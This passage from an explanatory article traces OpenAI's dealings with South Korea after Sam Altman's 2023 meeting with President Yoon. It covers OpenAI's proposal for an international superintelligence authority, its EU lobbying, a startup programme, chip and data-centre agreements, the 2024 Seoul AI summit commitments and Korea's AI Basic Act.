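The strict rules would apply to superintelligence, the post's term for future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. OpenAI wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or resources, such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and limit how widely developers deployed a system. OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits.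 It placed the systems of the time in this group and considered their risks comparable to those of other internet technologies.

The model for this authority was the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. Altman promoted the idea in Abu Dhabi on 6 June, three days before he met Yoon, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023), an Associated Press story published by Euronews. He spoke of "existential risk" but said AI was "not that dangerous today", though it could become dangerous fast.

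This distinction makes the two suggestions compatible. A Korean startup building an app on GPT-4 would face few restrictions, or only the rules of its own sector, while the government helped design international controls for far more powerful systems.

Yoon, however, had asked for international norms to be set quickly against the side effects of ChatGPT, an existing product that OpenAI's post would have exempted from licences and audits. In the presidential office's account, Altman simply agreed with him. Altman may have explained the distinction and officials left it out, or he and Yoon may have agreed on the need for "norms" but meant different things by the word.

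OpenAI's post suggested that individual countries could enforce parts of the system before an international agency existed. To lead in this way, a country would need inspectors, tests and legal power over its most advanced developers, all of which would restrict business, even if only a few companies. South Korea could therefore follow both suggestions only if it knew where the threshold lay, and the post gave no figure.

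Critics saw a commercial motive in OpenAI's position on which AI systems needed strict rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published eleven days after the Seoul meeting, described documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission. In a seven-page paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system under the draft AI Act, a classification that would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classified AI as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and proposed relying on the Act's labelling rules instead.

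The text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out that amendment and placed a smaller set of duties on makers of foundation models. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital-rights group, summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

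Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the documents don't show that OpenAI caused them. They also don't quite show that OpenAI argued for one thing in public and the opposite in private, because in both its 2022 paper and its 2023 post it asked for light rules for the models it was then selling. But OpenAI benefited at once from light rules for current products, while strict rules for superintelligence wouldn't restrict it until it built something close to that. Altman's advice to Yoon was similar, with restrictions cut immediately and international norms set at some later date.

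By September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for its hacking ability. The US government reviewed the model under a voluntary arrangement, which Altman called a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said closer engagement with governments around the world would matter more as AI advanced.

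## What followed, from the startup programme to the Korean office and chip agreements

Only the startup programme has a documented link to Altman's visit in June 2023. OpenAI's Korean office, its deals with Kakao, Samsung and SK, and South Korea's AI law all came later, and most have simpler explanations than the visit.

### The startup programme

The joint programme that the ministry opened in the autumn of 2023 had two categories. In the first, developers, would-be founders and AI startups could propose a new service built on OpenAI's API. In the second, open only to AI startups, applicants had to propose a new business that combined AI with a field such as AI chips, robots or transport, The Asia Business Daily reported.

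The ministry received 220 applications in two weeks. OpenAI employees judged the written entries and passed 42 firms, which presented their ideas in Seoul on 14 December, according to Platum's *MSS has selected Korean startups that will collaborate with OpenAI*. The ministry had planned to send seven finalists from each category to the United States, but nine of the 14 winners came from the API category and five from the category for joint work in chips and robotics. The second category may have drawn weaker ideas or fewer entries.

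The final took place at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 14 March 2024. Altman made an unplanned appearance of about ten minutes and took questions, including some on GPT-5 and chip production. The ministry then chose ten firms using OpenAI's evaluations and its own eligibility rules. The descriptions in this table come from Wowtale's *OpenAI Selects 10 Korean Startups for AI Support Program*.

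| Firm | Project |
|---|---|
| Asleep | Sleep management using sleep analysis and language models |
| Cliwant | Language-model services for bidding |
| DKMediInfo | Nursing records, using virtual patient data |
| Learn Korean in Korean | Prompts and training data to improve ChatGPT's Korean |
| Marinachain | Carbon accounting for shipping and ports |
| NextPayments | AI tools for physical shops |
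| NineWatt | Energy analysis of buildings |
| Turing | Personalised maths teaching |
| Waddle | Voice guidance based on shopping images |
| Weraser | Automatic entry of shipping documents |

None of the ten proposed a chip, although Lee Young had told Yoon that her ministry and OpenAI were discussing work with chip startups. Altman had asked in Seoul for help with ChatGPT's Korean, and Learn Korean in Korean came closest to offering it.

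Each firm could receive up to 200 million won (about $150,000), but reports disagree about who paid. In March 2024, The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry provided the money and OpenAI provided credits for its services, mentoring and consulting. Wowtale and The Korea Daily's *OpenAI to ‘hopefully’ partner with Samsung and SK, CEO Sam Altman says* reported the same arrangement. But in February 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Sam Altman Shares Know-How with Korean Developers through 'OpenAI Hands-On Event'* said the same sum came from OpenAI.

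The ministry almost certainly paid the winners. In December 2023 it was already planning to fund them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups Selects Startups for Collaboration with OpenAI*, and the 2025 article was written almost a year after the grant. The 2024 reports probably all relied on the ministry's announcement, so they are not independent, but a ministry is unlikely to be wrong about its own budget.

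OpenAI's contribution was therefore services and advice. None of the reports mentions OpenAI buying a share in any of the ten firms, so the programme was not the investment Altman had said he was exploring. It is unclear whether OpenAI has put money into any other Korean startup.

OpenAI invited all ten firms to Builder Lab, a private event at a Seoul hotel on 4 February 2025, where its staff taught company heads and chief technology officers how to build products with its API. The invitation is little evidence of how the firms were doing as businesses.

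### Kakao and the Korean office

Altman signed a partnership with Kakao on the day of Builder Lab. Kakao would use ChatGPT in its new AI services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI partners with one of South Korea’s tech giants* (2025). This was a change for Kakao, which had asked the government in March 2023 for support against foreign systems such as ChatGPT.

Kakao's developers had attended the 2023 round table, but Fortune attributed the deal to OpenAI's search for allies at a time when DeepSeek had just shaken the industry. Kim Jang-hyun, a data science professor at Sungkyunkwan University, suggested that OpenAI might use South Korea as a testing ground because users there are loyal, frequent and technically skilled.

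OpenAI launched its Korean operation in September 2025, more than two years after Altman said he was considering a Seoul office. ChatGPT had passed 20 million monthly users in South Korea that August, as Son (2025) reported in *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Korea*. A market that large would have justified an office even without the 2023 talks.

Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, described its work at a first-anniversary press conference on 9 September 2026 (Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'*). In June the company had begun showing advertisements to some Korean ChatGPT users, which Kim called a test. It was talking to several Korean infrastructure companies about running its models on computers in Korea. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, had become the Korean pilot partner for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme.

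Reporters also asked about the government's funding of Korean AI models, which could compete with OpenAI's. Kim welcomed the funding and argued that it would train people and strengthen suppliers that OpenAI also needs. The argument is reasonable, though the head of a foreign company's local office was unlikely to criticise the policy in public.

### Chips and data centres

Altman returned to South Korea in January 2024, seven months after advising Yoon to focus on semiconductors. He was trying at the time to raise billions of dollars for a network of chip factories. Citing one unnamed person, Yoolim Lee (2024) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is meeting the world’s top two producers* that he was scheduled to meet the heads of Samsung's memory, foundry, and system LSI (non-memory chip design) divisions. Lee also reported that the purpose of the trip was unclear. If the schedule is right,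 Altman was interested in processors as well as memory, as he had been when he spoke to Yoon.

The talks continued for almost two years. In March 2024 Altman told the visiting startups that Samsung and SK hynix were "fantastic" companies and that he hoped to work with them. In February 2025 he discussed high-bandwidth memory with SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won and SK hynix chief executive Kwak Noh-jung. Chey visited OpenAI's headquarters in early July, according to The Korea Times' *SK Group chief, OpenAI CEO discuss AI cooperation* (2025).

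OpenAI signed its Korean agreements on 1 October 2025, when Altman was in Seoul again. They were part of Stargate, OpenAI's plan to build very large data centres with partners. The main documents were letters of intent and memoranda of understanding, which set out what the parties plan to do but usually don't bind them.

| Korean party | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Letter of intent | Memory supply and other AI infrastructure |
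| SK Group | Letter of intent | Memory supply |
| SK Telecom | Memorandum | A data centre in the southwest |
| Science Ministry | Non-binding agreement | AI in the regions and the public sector, and support for AI startups |

Samsung projected that OpenAI would need up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to *Samsung, SK join Altman’s Stargate AI chip project* (Jie, 2025). A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a manufacturer makes many chips at once. The same article gives this number as a production target for SK hynix. The two figures should not be added together, because *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes 900,000 as the demand set out in the agreements with both companies.

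The world's DRAM factories could process a little over two million wafers a month in 2025, so OpenAI alone would have taken about 40% of their capacity. Production can grow, but new chip plants take years to build. Jie also makes clear in a 2026 report that OpenAI's figure was a target, not a binding order.

The data centres were more modest, at 20 megawatts each. OpenAI planned one with Samsung in Pohang, on the southeast coast, and one with SK in South Jeolla Province, in the southwest. Son names SK hynix as the partner for the second, but SK Telecom signed the memorandum and is more likely to be leading the project. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy aide, told reporters that the government had persuaded OpenAI to build outside the capital. Samsung's construction and shipbuilding companies also agreed to explore floating data centres, which could be easier to cool.

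By then South Korea had a new president, Lee Jae Myung, who met Altman the same day. Lee told him that AI could not spread without semiconductors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Sam Altman*. Altman had told Yoon something similar.

The link between these agreements and the 2023 visit is weak. Jie wrote in 2025 that Chey and Altman had reportedly worked closely since 2023, which is consistent with the visit having helped bring about the agreements, but Jie did not mention the meeting with Yoon. OpenAI would probably have approached Samsung and SK hynix anyway, because it needed memory chips and they made most of the world's supply.

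The supply agreements also cover the chips South Korea already made well, whereas Altman's first suggestion to Yoon and his offer to the founders had both concerned processors. OpenAI is developing its own accelerators with Broadcom, an American company. SamMobile (2026), a website about Samsung products, mentioned reports in June 2026 that work on a custom AI chip with Samsung had paused. This mention is weak evidence that the project existed and even weaker evidence about why it stopped.

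### Progress on the agreements in 2026

OpenAI had no news about the Korean data centres on the first anniversary of its local office. Kim Kyung-hoon said they were taking much longer than expected because the technology had changed so quickly that OpenAI now needed different data centres from those it had imagined in October 2025. He said the partners were still talking and he hoped to have good news soon.

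Altman had planned to visit in mid-June 2026 and meet Samsung, Naver and Kakao. OpenAI postponed the trip two days beforehand, citing "unavoidable personal circumstances", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sam Altman, OpenAI CEO, Postpones Korea Visit*. The Korea Times reported that Altman's second daughter had just been born, which fits OpenAI's statement much better than SamMobile's suggestion of a possible link to the paused chip project. Altman did attend the G7 summit in France on 17 June. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and another executive still came to a developer event in South Korea on 15 June but held no separate meetings with Samsung, according to DigitalToday.

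President Lee and Altman met again on 24 July in San Francisco, where Lee was hosting an AI summit. They discussed large-scale adoption of ChatGPT and support for cybersecurity, according to Han's *Sam Altman* (2026). Cherney and Yang of Reuters reported that Lee also met separately with the heads of Nvidia, Anthropic and Broadcom.

President Lee's office announced that Korean and global technology companies had agreed to pursue joint projects, including a chip partnership worth $950 billion. These agreements may not lead to orders, and it is unclear how much of this, if any, involves OpenAI.

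Altman finally reached Seoul on 30 October for a two-day trip. He brought executives including Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice president for hardware, as Park Jong-jin (2026) reported in *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동*. On 31 October, about 50 executives from Samsung's technology, finance and biotechnology businesses attended a seminar with him on how companies can use AI, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026). Samsung was therefore meeting OpenAI as a possible customer as well as a supplier. Altman also had lunch with Chey and executives from SK hynix and SK Telecom. They did not disclose the topics, but Park expected that they had discussed memory supply and the data centres.

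OpenAI had little bargaining power over memory. Samsung had just announced that it had sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it would make in 2027. SK hynix said that firm contracts and continuing negotiations effectively covered its production through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. TrendForce expected the average price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027, partly because buyers were moving to HBM4, a newer and more expensive generation.

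Altman told Yoon in 2023 that demand for memory would rise sharply. It did, and OpenAI now had to bear the cost. Some of the memory that Samsung and SK hynix have already sold may be going to OpenAI, but neither company has disclosed OpenAI's share. As of November 2026 there was no public sign of a binding order on the scale of the 2025 letters, or of a finished Korean data centre.

### AI rules after the visit

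South Korea took a leading role in international AI rules less than a year after Altman recommended it. On 21 and 22 May 2024 it hosted the AI Seoul Summit jointly with Britain, which had held the first such summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoon co-chaired the leaders' session. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and Naver, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which contained three main promises:

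1. Each company would set thresholds beyond which the severe risks of a model would be intolerable.
2. It would publish a framework explaining how it would keep risks below those thresholds, in time for the next summit, in France.
3. It would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

The commitments were voluntary, and the companies chose their own thresholds. OpenAI had published a framework of this kind in December 2023, so signing required little new from it. The summit fell well short of the international inspectorate that OpenAI had proposed before Altman's first visit. The Asia Business Daily reported that Altman again proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in a February 2025 interview with the Japanese newspaper Nihon Keizai Shimbun.

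Yoon's government already wanted to lead on AI norms before it met Altman, and Britain's summit gave it the opportunity. Altman at most encouraged the plan.

At home, South Korea added rules. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act supports the industry with measures such as help for research and data centres, but it also creates duties:

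- Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and label what it produces.
- Providers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and hiring, must manage its risks and provide for human oversight.
- Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The decree that implements the Act applies this duty to models whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.

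The Act fits poorly with Altman's advice to remove restrictions on business, because South Korea had no general AI law before it. But the burden is light, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The Korean threshold for powerful models resembles the one in OpenAI's 2023 proposal, but lawmakers had other examples to follow. An American executive order of October 2023 had used the same number of calculations, and the EU's AI Act a tenth as many.

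In October 2025, at the briefing on President Lee's meeting with Altman, Kim Yong-beom hinted at talks on easing the separation of industrial and financial capital, a long-standing rule that has limited the power of South Korea's conglomerates. This was the closest the government came to linking OpenAI's plans with a particular restriction. Son's report does not attribute the idea of easing the rule to Altman.
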